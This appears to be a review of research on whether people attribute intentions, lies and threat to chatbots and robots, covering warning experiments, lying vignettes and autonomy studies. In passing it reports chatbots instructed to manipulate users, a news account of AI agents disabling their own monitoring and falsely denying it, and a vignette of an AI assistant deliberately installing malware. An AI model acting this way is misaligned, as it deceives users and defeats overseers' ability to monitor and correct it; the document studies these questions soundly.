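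People tend to assume that a chatbot has good intentions when nobody warns them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which the researchers had instructed to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. Participants who received no warning rated their trust in its good intentions at 5.02 out of 7 on average. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people did not notice that a chatbot was trying to change their moral judgments, and they found it as likable as a neutral one.

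Smith and colleagues gave about half of their participants a warning after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, the screen marked replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could click to see the exact words and the hidden aim. Average trust in the chatbot's intentions was 3.51 in the warned group, 1.5 points lower than in the group without a warning. The 2023 warning lowered trust by about half as much, although the question was different. This fits the idea that people believe a warning when they can check it against the conversation. Even so, participants challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent of their messages.

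People may also accept that a chatbot has an aim without thinking that the aim is bad. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, which argued for the policy using facts and evidence. They told one group only that it was talking to an AI, and told another that the AI also had instructions to change participants' opinions and not to admit this. Support for the policy rose by 13.1 points out of 100 in the first group and 6.3 in the second.

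The disclosure therefore halved the chatbot's influence, but most people who read it still didn't seem to feel manipulated. Average agreement that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them rose from about 2.6 to 3.2 out of 7, below the midpoint. Average agreement that it had tried to influence or persuade them was about 5.2. Participants evidently distinguished persuasion from manipulation, which may be another reason so few people in 2023 accepted a statement that called the chatbot manipulative.

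This experiment also shows how a feedback loop could start. Of the people who knew about the chatbot's instructions, 15.5 per cent openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.5 per cent of those who knew only that it was an AI. The chatbot had no information about which disclosure people had seen, but it could respond to their disagreement. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no difference in the length of the chatbot's messages, but they don't report whether the tone of the messages changed.

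A warning about language models in general can make people less easily persuaded by a particular chatbot. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models "can also have motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The participants then discussed politics with a chatbot that was trying to change their views. The warnings reduced the change by 48 per cent. In the second of the two experiments, also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole did not fall significantly. These results fit Liu's suggestion about general suspicion quite well, provided that the suspicion is limited to the conversation at hand.

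However, the 2023 warning was about selling, and the newer evidence on selling is less encouraging. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which people who often read e-books chose one to receive after the study. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random as "sponsored" and told the chatbot to promote those books. Without a warning, 61.2 per cent of participants chose a sponsored book, and only 22 per cent reported noticing any bias. When the researchers warned people about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5 per cent still chose one, which was not a significant reduction.

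These participants may have believed the warning but seen no reason to act on it. A bookseller who wants to sell a novel can still be right that the customer will like it. The book in this study was also free. The warning might have had more effect if people had been spending their own money or, as in the 2023 experiment, looking for help with their mental health.

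## Whether people say a machine can lie

In *Can a Robot Lie?* (2021), the philosopher Markus Kneer described a hotel receptionist who tells a guest something he believes to be false, and asked participants whether the receptionist had lied. Some participants read that the receptionist was a person and others that he was a robot.

### What makes a statement a lie

In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. Coleman and Kay tested these criteria in 1981 with eight stories, one for each combination of criteria met or not met. The speaker's belief had the most influence on whether people called the statement a lie, and whether the statement was actually false had the least. When a speaker tried to deceive someone but accidentally told the truth, 70 per cent still said she was lying.

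Philosophers disagree about whether a lie has to meet all three. According to Viebahn's *What does it take to tell a lie?*, the only widely accepted requirement is that a liar asserts something she does not believe. Kneer gives an example that makes an intention to deceive seem unnecessary. Sally, who is married, is having an affair with her colleague Sue, and everyone at the office knows. As the two leave the Christmas party together, Sally announces that she will drop Sue off on her way home. Most people call such bald-faced statements lies, though nobody is likely to believe them. However, people also tend to say that the speaker intended to deceive.

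A machine can make a false statement, as a slow clock does, but it is doubtful whether a machine can disbelieve what it says or intend to deceive anyone. Someone who calls a machine a liar therefore seems to credit it with at least a belief, and probably an intention to deceive.

### A receptionist called Ken

Kneer recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed the answers of 333. They read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel, who was described as either an experienced employee or an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence. Ken knows that the manager does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and does not want visitors. One Monday a guest asks to see her. Ken thinks she is in her office, but replies, "The manager is currently not in the hotel."

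In one version Mary was in her office, so the statement was false. In the other she had just gone out on errands and Ken didn't know, so the statement was accidentally true. Each participant read one of the four combinations and answered yes or no to whether Ken lied and whether he intended to deceive the guest. Kneer shows the answers about intention only in a chart, but approximate percentages can be calculated from the published regression results.

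| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Lied, statement false | 92% | 92% |
| Lied, statement accidentally true | 75% | 64% |
| Intended to deceive, statement false | 83% | 85% |
| Intended to deceive, statement accidentally true | 97% | 78% |

People were equally willing to call the human and the robot liars when the statement was false. Fewer people said the robot had lied than said the human had when the statement was accidentally true, but the 11-point gap could easily be due to chance with groups of this size.

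When the statement was accidentally true, 97 per cent of people thought the human intended to deceive, compared with 78 per cent for the robot, a statistically significant difference. Kneer thinks this probably explains why somewhat fewer people said the robot had lied in that version. The results are consistent with that explanation. If only people who saw an intention to deceive called the statement a lie, then 77 per cent of them did so for the human and 82 per cent for the robot.

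But the gap is fairly weak evidence that people hesitate to see deceptive intentions in robots. It arose mostly because the *human's* figure was 14 points higher when his statement was true than when it was false, although his thoughts were the same in both versions. The robot's figure changed much less, from 85 to 78 per cent. Excluding some readers may also have affected the result. The analysis included 190 readers of the false version and only 143 of the true one, probably because more readers of the true version failed a question about whether Ken's statement was true. Those who passed had read the story closely, and may have paid more attention to what Ken was trying to do.

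More people called the false statement a lie than saw an intention to deceive. One of Kneer's reviewers suggested that some participants saw an "indifferent lie", in which the speaker does not care whether the listener forms a false belief. For example, Ken might only have wanted to keep the guest away from Mary's door. If the reviewer is right, a few participants attributed a belief to the robot, and perhaps an aim, but no intention to deceive.

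### Equal blame for the robot

Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7. They blamed the robot almost exactly as much as the human, and they blamed both more when the statement was actually false. When Mary happened to be out, the statement was true and the guest wasn't misled, and people often judge an attempted wrong more leniently when it fails by luck.

By contrast, in research by Bigman and colleagues, a biased algorithm usually caused less outrage than a biased person. One difference is that the participants who judged the algorithm had to decide for themselves whether it had a motive, while Kneer's participants read what Ken thought and why the manager would want the guest kept away. Ken also gains nothing from the lie. He tells it to protect Mary's afternoon, so participants could call the robot a liar without thinking it selfish.

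Blaming a robot is also easy because, as *It's the AI's fault, not mine* points out, an AI does not suffer the consequences that blame has for a person. Robot Ken, for example, will not lose a job or a friend. A participant who gives him a blame rating of 5 out of 7 may therefore mean less by it than one who gives the human the same rating.

### How much the story settles in advance

The main objection to this experiment is that the story supplies the agency that people might otherwise deny. Participants read that the robot "can take its own decision", that it "knows" Mary's routine and that it "thinks" she is in her office. The story thus established that the robot disbelieved its own statement, so participants did not have to decide whether a robot can do so. They could also easily infer an intention to deceive, since they knew that Ken wanted to keep the guest away and had said the opposite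 of what he thought.

Anyone who doubted that robots have beliefs could answer only "yes" or "no", with no way to express that doubt. Such a person would probably have answered as if the question were about a character in a fairy tale. Most of us would agree that the wolf lied to Little Red Riding Hood when he pretended to be her grandmother, even though we don't think real wolves can lie.

People also seem much less willing to see intentions in the AI they use. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports a survey of American adults from September 2025. Of the 353 people who answered a question about whether their main AI assistant had intentions, 37 per cent said it probably or definitely did, 47 per cent said it probably or definitely did not, and 16 per cent were unsure. The sample is too small to establish that more American adults would say no than yes.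 Still, 37 per cent is less than half the share who said that robot Ken intended to deceive. The comparison is rough, because an advanced robot in a story may be more capable than a chatbot, and the two studies are four years apart.

Experiments with robots show a similar contrast. In a study by Banks, participants attributed mental states equally to robots and humans that behaved in the same way. Yet when Banks asked directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60 per cent said no.

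In Kneer's defence, people do not accept every mental state that a story about a robot might suggest. He cites an experiment he ran with Mikalonytė in which participants judged paintings made by an artificial agent. Even those who accepted that a painting was art were unwilling to say that the agent had wanted to make it or had made it intentionally. People may be more inclined to look for intentions when someone has done wrong, but we could conclude this only if the stories about lying and painting used words such as "knows" and "thinks" to the same extent.

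Researchers could test the objection by rewriting one paragraph to say that the hotel's computer system listed Mary as present and that the robot told the guest she was out, without mentioning what the robot thought or decided. Participants could then choose whether the robot lied, malfunctioned or followed an instruction from the hotel. If nine in ten still said it lied, the result would be much more convincing.

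Some researchers also argue that the yes-or-no format produces too many accusations of lying when the statement is true, because participants answer from the speaker's point of view. *Does lying require objective falsity?* presents three experiments against this claim and concludes that, in the ordinary sense of the word, a true statement can be a lie. If that is right, the format is no reason to doubt the finding that 64 per cent of participants said robot Ken lied when he accidentally told the truth. It would still not show whether those participants really believed that a robot can think.

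### Knowledge with and without quotation marks

People might say that a robot "knows" something just as they say that a self-driving car "wants" to change lanes. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tried to find out whether people mean this literally. They consider two ways the intentional stance might lead people to blame a machine. People may talk of knowledge and desire without thinking, and take it back when someone points it out. Or they may mean what they say, in which case they should keep to it even when they can choose more cautious words.

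The 513 American participants read about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company and uses a fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot "which can make its own decisions". Half of the versions stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, and half stated that Jarvis did not. In some versions a dry season followed and many people in the area became ill, while in others heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody became ill.

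After some other questions, participants saw four statements on one screen and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 7:

- Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater.
- Jarvis "knew" he would pollute it.
- Jarvis had information that he would pollute it.
- Jarvis was aware that he would pollute it.

When Jarvis was a robot, people did not agree less with the plain statement than with the cautious ones, as they should have if they thought that a robot only "knows" things in a manner of speaking. Differences between the four wordings were small and did not depend significantly on whether Jarvis was a robot, a person or a company. Stuart and Kneer conclude that people were attributing knowledge in the full sense.

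This only partly answers the objection about figurative language. Participants did not have to choose between the statements, and anyone who knows something also has information about it, so a person could consistently agree with all four. They had also rated the plain statement on an earlier screen and may have wanted their answers to match. Most importantly, half of them had read the sentence "Jarvis knows this", so those who then agreed that Jarvis knew were reporting the story correctly. The experiment therefore has the same weakness as the one about Ken. A better test would describe only what the robot's sensors recorded and what it did, then have people choose the most accurate wording.

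Knowing that something will happen is also different from wanting it to. Participants rated whether Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the groundwater, and the average was below the midpoint in every version, with no significant difference between the robot, the person and the company. That makes sense, because a farmer who uses a harmful fertilizer usually wants to grow potatoes, not to pollute. The experiment is therefore, at most, evidence that people literally attribute knowledge to robots, and does not show that they would literally attribute an intention to deceive.

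The blame ratings were less equal than in the story about Ken. When people in the area had become ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They even blamed it less than they blamed a robot that had taken the same risk without making anyone ill. Stuart and Kneer call this the *inverse outcome effect* and suggest that people look for a responsible human when the harm is serious. The evidence is thin, since the difference between the two robots was only just significant when Jarvis knew the risk and not significant when he didn't. If the effect is real, it may help explain why robot Ken, whose lie did nobody serious harm, was blamed as much as a person.

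### False statements by real chatbots

*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, which used vignettes to study deceptive robots, reports that 78.6 per cent of participants named no deceiver other than the robot in the part about a robot that lies. Rosero, a researcher on the study, told PsyPost that such studies provide a baseline for further experiments to confirm or dispute. Researchers could ask the same questions about chatbots, which are familiar to people and now make false statements to users every day.

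Most research on false statements by chatbots treats them as errors. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about false, inaccurate or misleading information from ChatGPT, which they call "banal" deception. By this definition, a wrong date in a history answer is deceptive even if nothing in the system was aimed at producing a false belief. The wrong date would meet only one of the criteria for lying that Coleman and Kay tested, which is that the statement is false.

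Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* considered three kinds of chatbot error, including biased answers and invented information. Forty per cent of the comments about a biased answer described it as a minor error. One participant said they would not be angry, "because it's one mistake", but would expect another and probably stop using the chatbot. People might react this way to an unreliable calculator, but most would be angry with a liar even the first time. However, the survey asked how people would feel if a chatbot "made this mistake", and that wording ruled out a deliberate falsehood. Kneer's story has the opposite problem, because its wording presupposes one.

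*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment from November 2026 in which each participant had five conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about a set of questions. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for particular answers as persuasively as it could, and had explicitly allowed it to give false information. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor". The design would suit a study of lying very well. After revealing the instructions, researchers could show people one of the advisor's false statements and ask whether the model had lied, made a mistake or done as it was told.

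People may soon have to judge, outside experiments, whether an AI system can lie. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that falsely denied what it had done, according to the ABC News report *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*.

Specialists would find it hard to say whether such a denial is a lie. Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, holds that a system can deceive only if it can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. But a language model might deny something merely because a character in that situation would be likely to deny it. Dung and Thormann (2026) argue that such role play is inherently difficult to distinguish from intentional behaviour, and that it is often unclear what the role-play view predicts.

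No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the same people how much agency they see in a language model and whether it can lie. Ladak and colleagues, whose participants gave Cicero the highest agency score of any AI, did not ask about lying. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Kneer and Stuart, in which participants attributed more mental states to a more cognitively sophisticated AI system and blamed it more. If this applies to lying, people should be more willing to call a chatbot's false statement a lie when they think the chatbot can plan. It's also possible that planning hardly matters and only perceived intentions do.

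### One chatbot's wrongdoing and the reputation of the rest

Someone who catches one chatbot lying may start to distrust others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) used a story about sabotage to test whether people's judgments spread in this way, an effect they call *moral spillover*.

In the first experiment, 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a person. In one version, the assistant followed the standard procedure for downloading software. In the other, it deliberately downloaded malicious software to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind on its work, and several colleagues got into trouble. Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to act immorally, such as by doing something illegal after an authority had told it not to. They also answered these questions about chatbot or human assistants in general.

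The second experiment had 684 participants and made the assistant less typical of its group. The assistant now had a name, Ezal, and participants rated all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. These are the average ratings of each group's immorality, from 1 to 7, among people who had read about one of its members:

| | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 |
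| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Reading about a chatbot's sabotage raised participants' rating of chatbot assistants by more than a point. Reading about a human's sabotage raised their rating of human assistants by 0.82 points, which was not significantly less. But when participants judged AIs or humans in general, the assistant's behaviour affected their opinion of AIs and made practically no difference to their opinion of humans. Those who had read about an AI's sabotage also thought that AIs in general deserved less moral concern.

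Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and write that people judged AIs more harshly than humans. That is true of the *change* in the ratings, but even after reading about the sabotage, people expected less immorality from AIs (3.61) than from humans (4.15). They had started with a fairly good opinion of AIs and a fairly poor one of humanity, and they could learn little new about humanity from a single bad assistant.

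It can also be reasonable to generalise more from one AI than from one person. Many copies of a chatbot run on the same model, so if one copy sabotages an office, the others might do the same in the same situation. Two human assistants have no such connection. This argument is weaker for AIs in general, because they come from different companies and are built for different purposes. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as a homogeneous group, but they did not test this explanation.

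Distrust may spread even when people see no bad intentions. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues about errors in government welfare programmes. People generalised more from an AI's failure to other AIs than from a person's failure to other people, although the failures were mistakes rather than moral wrongs. Participants who read about the sabotage might similarly have concluded that AI systems are prone to go wrong, and expressed this on the only scales they were given.

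As in the stories about Ken and Jarvis, the researchers supplied the motive. Participants read that the chatbot acted intentionally and wanted an excuse for late work, which apparently confused some of them. The analysis excluded about 18 per cent of the people recruited, and Manoli and colleagues report that more people than they expected failed one question in particular, which asked whether the assistant was an AI or a human. They suggest that assumptions about what AIs can do may have caused the confusion. If so, the exclusions removed some of the people who found it hardest to imagine a chatbot with a selfish motive, and the remaining participants may have been unusually willing to accept one.

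## Autonomy, sentience and perceived threat

It seems natural to be warier of a machine that acts on its own than of one that waits for instructions. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tested this by describing an imaginary AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. They define autonomy as the capacity to govern oneself and sentience as the capacity to sense and feel. Stories about AI often combine the two, so someone who fears a robot in a film may be reacting to its autonomy, its sentience or both.

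### An assistant called Corion

The team began with three pilot studies of 374 American adults. In one, 124 people explained what "autonomy" and "sentience" meant to them. They associated autonomy with independence, freedom, decision-making and control, and sentience with feeling, thinking, awareness and consciousness. In another, 100 people ranked capacities by how well they fitted each word. Their idea of sentience centred on emotions, pain and pleasure, but they considered free will part of both sentience and autonomy. The remaining 150 people tried out the descriptions for the main experiments.

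Corion was a "smart artificial assistant" that did calculations, solved problems, and searched for and summarised information. Each description had seven statements and a short example. The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time. In the example, it switched itself on when a cool breeze lowered the temperature of the room, then gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. The non-autonomous Corion could never turn itself on and stayed off until someone needed a calculation. The sentient Corion had moods and emotions and felt intense pleasure at the same breeze, while the non-sentient one felt nothing.

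All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime after its colleagues had stopped. They rated Corion's autonomy, sentience and mind from 0 to 100. They also used seven-point scales to say whether robots and AIs in general deserve respect and fairness, whether they may harm people, and whether governments should ban certain kinds of advanced AI.

### What each description changed

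The first experiment (254 people) varied only autonomy, and the second (256 people) varied only sentience. In the third (741 people) and fourth (1,451 people), everyone read one description of an AI's autonomy and one of its sentience, so about a quarter of them read about an AI that was autonomous but not sentient. The fourth experiment repeated the third without using the words "autonomy" and "sentience" as labels.

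The table shows how far each description raised the average rating, in standard deviations. The figures for the fourth experiment are approximate because they were calculated from the published test statistics. A dash means the difference was not statistically significant.

| | Autonomy, 1st experiment | Sentience, 2nd experiment | Autonomy, 4th experiment | Sentience, 4th experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
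| Corion's autonomy | 3.20 | 1.64 | 2.55 | 0.43 |
| Corion's sentience | 1.30 | 2.91 | 0.24 | 2.55 |
| Corion's mind | 1.47 | 2.14 | 0.71 | 1.97 |
| AIs deserve respect | 0.44 | – | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| AIs deserve fairness | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| AIs may harm people | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.11 | – |
| Support for bans | – | 0.30 | – | – |

Sentience raised perceived mind more than autonomy did, partly because the mind scale included "having feelings" and participants had just read that the sentient Corion had feelings.

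Describing an AI as autonomous or as sentient raised moral consideration for it. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that sentience had the larger effect, and it did in the two experiments that varied both properties. The difference was clearest in the third experiment, where sentience raised agreement that AIs deserve respect by about 0.41 standard deviations and autonomy raised it by about 0.22. But in the first two experiments, the effects of sentience were no larger than those of autonomy. The story about unpaid overtime may also have made Corion easier to sympathise with than an assistant in a more pleasant situation.

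Only autonomy consistently raised perceived threat. Sentience raised it in the second experiment, but not in the third or fourth. Sentience also raised support for bans in the second experiment, but lowered it in the third and made no difference in the fourth. Autonomy never changed support for bans. In a 2017 study by Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, by contrast, people who read that robots were autonomous became more willing to halt robotics research.

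When Pauketat and colleagues combined all four experiments, the average effect was 0.70 standard deviations for autonomy and 0.90 for sentience. These averages are a poor measure of how much people's attitudes changed, because they include ratings of the property that participants had just read about.

### Inferring one property from the other

People who learned that Corion was either autonomous or sentient readily assumed it was both. In the first experiment, participants read nothing about Corion's feelings, yet they rated the autonomous version about 30 points higher on sentience than the non-autonomous one. In the second, participants rated the sentient version about 37 points higher on autonomy than the non-sentient one. These inferences were much weaker, but still present, when the text stated whether Corion had each property.

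Throughout, people inferred autonomy from sentience more strongly than they inferred sentience from autonomy. This fits the pilot studies, in which people counted free will as part of sentience. The example may explain some of the inference from autonomy to sentience. An assistant that switches itself on when a breeze cools the room seems to have noticed the breeze, and one of the sentience questions was whether Corion could perceive with its senses.

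These inferences may explain why sentience seemed threatening in only one experiment. People who read only that Corion had feelings may have assumed that it could also act on its own, and found its autonomy threatening, much as viewers of the companion video credited language models with capacities the narrator had never mentioned. When the text stated whether Corion was autonomous, saying that it had feelings didn't make it seem more threatening. Pauketat and colleagues favour this explanation, and an exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment supports it. They also consider whether a change in news coverage of AI could explain the difference. The experiments can't completely rule this out, because the third was run after the release of ChatGPT and the first two apparently before it.

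### How much warier autonomy makes people

These experiments give only limited support to the claim that people become warier as they see more agency. Autonomy raised perceived threat by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment, about 0.24 in the third and about 0.11 in the fourth. In the fourth experiment, a randomly chosen person who had read about an autonomous Corion would be more worried than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if autonomy made no difference. Yet the descriptions greatly changed how autonomous Corion seemed. In the first experiment, its average autonomy rating was 75 in the group that read about an autonomous Corion and 12 in the other group.

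The effect may be small partly because the questions about harm concerned robots and AIs in general. Learning that one imaginary assistant can turn itself on gives a person who already worries about AI little reason to worry more. Questions about Corion itself might have shown a larger effect.

Other studies have found no such wariness. In the quiz by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT took more of its advice. In *Robocalypse?* (Stapels and Eyssel, 2021), 163 German students read about VIVA, a social robot for the home. In one version, VIVA waited for its owner to ask for music. In the other, it noticed the owner's nod and suggested some. Students liked the more autonomous version better (5.18 compared with 4.76 out of 7) and trusted it no less. This was a weak test, because they rated that version only slightly more autonomous (4.55 compared with 4.18).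 VIVA also used its independence to anticipate what its owner wanted, unlike Corion, which used it to stop doing its job.

A theoretical paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, gives reasons to expect that perceived agency can both increase and reduce trust. An AI that seems more agentic also seems more capable, which should increase trust. But people dislike betrayal, and a betrayal by something agentic feels worse than a fault in a tool, which should reduce trust. If this is right, the effect should depend on the task.

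### Autonomy, agency ratings and self-interest

Autonomy, in the sense of acting without direction, differs from the perceived agency that most surveys measure. A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor runs without direction but doesn't plan anything, while a chess program plans many moves ahead but only when someone starts a game. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, measures agency with the same two questions as Ladak and colleagues, about planning and self-control. A person could rate a system highly on both even if it never acts without permission.

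Neither autonomy nor planning implies self-interest, since a system can work well without supervision and gain nothing from it.

Pauketat and colleagues varied autonomy, which they defined broadly enough to include inner goals and motivations. When the assistant, Corion, abandons its calculations to read about the wind, it seems to be following its own curiosity. Participants who found this threatening may have been reacting to the lack of supervision or to the idea that Corion wanted something. The autonomy ratings were similarly broad, covering both self-control, which also appears in agency surveys, and deciding one's own goals. The researchers did not vary self-interest separately or ask about self-interest or deception, and Corion would not be deceiving anyone even if it read about the wind purely for enjoyment.

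### Threats without a motive

People can feel threatened by AI without thinking that it has a motive or would deceive them. An accountant may fear a program because it does her job well and never makes mistakes. A cyclist may fear a self-driving car because it might fail to see him. Both could agree with a statement used in the Corion experiments, that AIs "may be harmful to future generations of people".

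Autonomy can also increase the threat by making a system harder to control. An owner can prevent a machine from causing harm by leaving it off, but this precaution fails if the machine can turn itself on at any time, even if it is completely honest and would only cause harm by mistake.

People can feel threatened by an AI system without expecting it to deceive anyone. They can also expect deception without feeling threatened, as someone might who knows that Cicero deceives its opponents in Diplomacy. A rating of perceived threat is therefore not a reliable measure of whether people expect deception.

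*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between failures of reliability and strategic deception. It adds that a system can influence people by choosing which facts to disclose, without stating anything false. Users seem able to make part of this distinction. When Smith and colleagues warned people that a chatbot was manipulating them, its ethics ratings fell by 0.85 standard deviations and its capability ratings by 0.52. The warning changed what people thought of the chatbot's motives more than what they thought of its competence, and a general question about threat would combine these two judgments.

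### A robot that sells cars

No published study seems to have varied how much agency people see in a chatbot and then asked those people whether it would deceive them for its own benefit. The closest is probably *People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with a robot car seller. "Phantom costs" are the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. An earlier experiment, *Too good to be true* (2024), found that people suspect hidden reasons when a robot offers them money to eat a cookie.

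In the newer experiment, 855 Americans read about a used car worth $30,000. The seller was either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, and offered the car for $29,900 or $5,000. In one version, the seller was autonomous and could think independently and set prices without asking the manager. In the other, the seller had "limited competence and independent thought" and had to negotiate every price with the manager. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the seller was "motivated by self-interest" and whether there was a hidden agenda behind the discount.

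On average, people saw much more self-interest in Tim, the human seller (5.28), than in Salesbot, the robot (2.77). But autonomy raised Salesbot's rating by 0.88 points, almost as much as it raised Tim's. Across both sellers, autonomy also increased suspicion of a hidden agenda by a little over a third of a standard deviation. These results are better evidence than the Corion experiments that people see more selfish motives in a more independent machine. Still, even the autonomous Salesbot's average rating for self-interest was only about 3.2, below the midpoint of the scale.

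The experiment still can't settle the question. The autonomous seller was also "highly competent" and had sold more cars than anyone else at the dealership, so participants may have been reacting to a successful salesperson. A seller can also have a hidden agenda without saying anything false, and the agenda might be the dealership's. Whether perceived self-interest explains the extra suspicion of the robot is also unclear. Lebrun and colleagues report a small, barely significant effect of this kind in their results, but say in their discussion that it occurred only for the human seller.

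### How to test the link directly

A direct test would have people watch an AI agent do a job, such as finding the cheapest supplier for a small business. Half would see the agent work out all the steps itself, and the other half would see it reach the same result by following instructions one at a time. The materials would not mention feelings, motives or past success. To check that only perceived agency differed between the groups, researchers would ask separately about planning, self-control, intentions and competence.

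Researchers could vary autonomy independently of planning. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) shows how to do this with a working system. In one condition, the agent needed the participant's approval for every message. In another, it sent all messages by itself, and in a third it asked for approval only when it detected information that might be sensitive.

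Participants would then say how likely the agent would be to do each of the following, with the option of answering that it is incapable of it:

- report a wrong price by mistake
- knowingly report a false price because its developer would profit
- knowingly report a false price because it would benefit itself
- leave out a cheaper supplier for its own benefit, without stating anything false
- hide the fact that it had skipped part of the search

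The last item is based on *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, which distinguishes lies about the outside world from attempts to hide something about the robot itself. The question about mistakes is a control. If participants who saw the planning agent rated everything higher, including mistakes, that would mean they simply trusted it less overall.

People's answers may not match their behaviour, so the researchers could also let participants spend part of a bonus on checking the agent's prices. Half would read that the agent will keep running only if the customer accepts its recommendation, which gives it something to gain. If people expect self-serving deception from an agent that plans, the results might look like these invented figures for the share who pay to check:

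| | Agent has nothing to gain | Agent has something to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Follows single instructions | 30% | 32% |
| Plans by itself | 30% | 50% |

If the planning agent instead led 50 per cent of people to check in both columns, they would be doubting its accuracy rather than its motives.

Such an experiment would need many participants. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers need about 800 people. They need about 2,600 if the difference is as small as the effect of autonomy on perceived threat in the fourth Corion experiment. Detecting the pattern in the table would take about four times as many people as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because the pattern is a difference between two differences.

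## Whether people place motives in the system or in its developer

The hidden agenda people suspected in the car-selling experiment could have been Salesbot's own or the dealership's. The same ambiguity arises whenever someone distrusts a chatbot, because a company trained it, runs it and usually hopes to earn money from it. Researchers have asked people who controls a chatbot, who is responsible for its errors and who causes the harm it does. Most of these questions were not about motives, although the answers can look like evidence about them.

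Suppose a chatbot recommends an expensive hotel because the hotel pays the chatbot's developer for each booking, and the traveller later finds a better one next door. She can judge what made the difference (*cause*), who did something wrong (*blame*) and what someone was trying to achieve (*motive*). She would have booked elsewhere without the chatbot's advice, and the chatbot would have given other advice without the payments, so both were causes. She might blame the developer for taking the money. The developer's motive was income, but she may or may not think that the chatbot wanted anything. She can consistently call the chatbot the main cause and still blame only the developer.

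### Talking to the computer or to its programmer

Communication researchers use the term *source orientation* for who or what people think they are communicating with. Reeves and Nass proposed in 1996 that people respond to the nearest source. Television viewers, for example, react to the newsreader rather than the journalists who wrote the script. By the same reasoning, computer users should react to the computer itself.

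Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people who treat a computer socially are responding to an imagined programmer. In their first experiment, all participants had the same interaction with a computer. The researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers of the software. The two groups responded differently, which they should not have done if everyone already had a programmer in mind. The groups also differed in a second experiment, in which a hypothetical "networker" replaced the programmer.

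The politeness experiment by Nass, Moon and Carney supports the same conclusion. Someone who wanted to spare a programmer's feelings would have had just as much reason to be kind when answering on a different computer.

Sundar and Nass's findings have another possible explanation. People who are told they are dealing with programmers may suspect that a person is following the session, which would change most people's behaviour. They would then react differently from the computer group even if everyone had been vaguely aware of a programmer all along.

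Guzman (2019) asked people who used voice assistants such as Siri what they thought they were talking to. They answered that it was a machine, but they meant different things by this. Some thought they were talking to the phone itself and heard the voice *of* the machine. Others thought they were talking to an assistant separate from the phone, a voice *in* the machine. A model by Solomon and Wash (2014) allows for more possibilities, including the application, the programmers and the organisation behind them.

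But people who think they are talking to a chatbot may still think the conversation serves the purposes of the company behind it. A customer on the telephone knows that she is talking to an employee and that the company wants her money. Similarly, a user can respond to a chatbot and still have the company in mind when she wonders why the chatbot keeps mentioning the premium subscription. Source orientation does suggest that users may not think of the company unless something prompts them to. This would fit the interviews about Day, in which a participant called the chatbot the "mastermind" of an agenda that researchers had given it.

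### What users say about control and responsibility

In *Who's Sorry Now*, the study of chatbot apologies, participants rated how far chatbots control and are responsible for their own decisions, their actions and the consequences. The average was only 2.53 out of 7. Participants then explained their ratings, and two researchers sorted the explanations into categories:

| Explanation | Share |
|---|---|
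| A chatbot is only programmed code | 39.49% |
| Humans create and control it | 30.77% |
| It is a machine without consciousness | 30.26% |
| It should be more capable or have more control | 2.56% |
| It can do harm | 1.54% |

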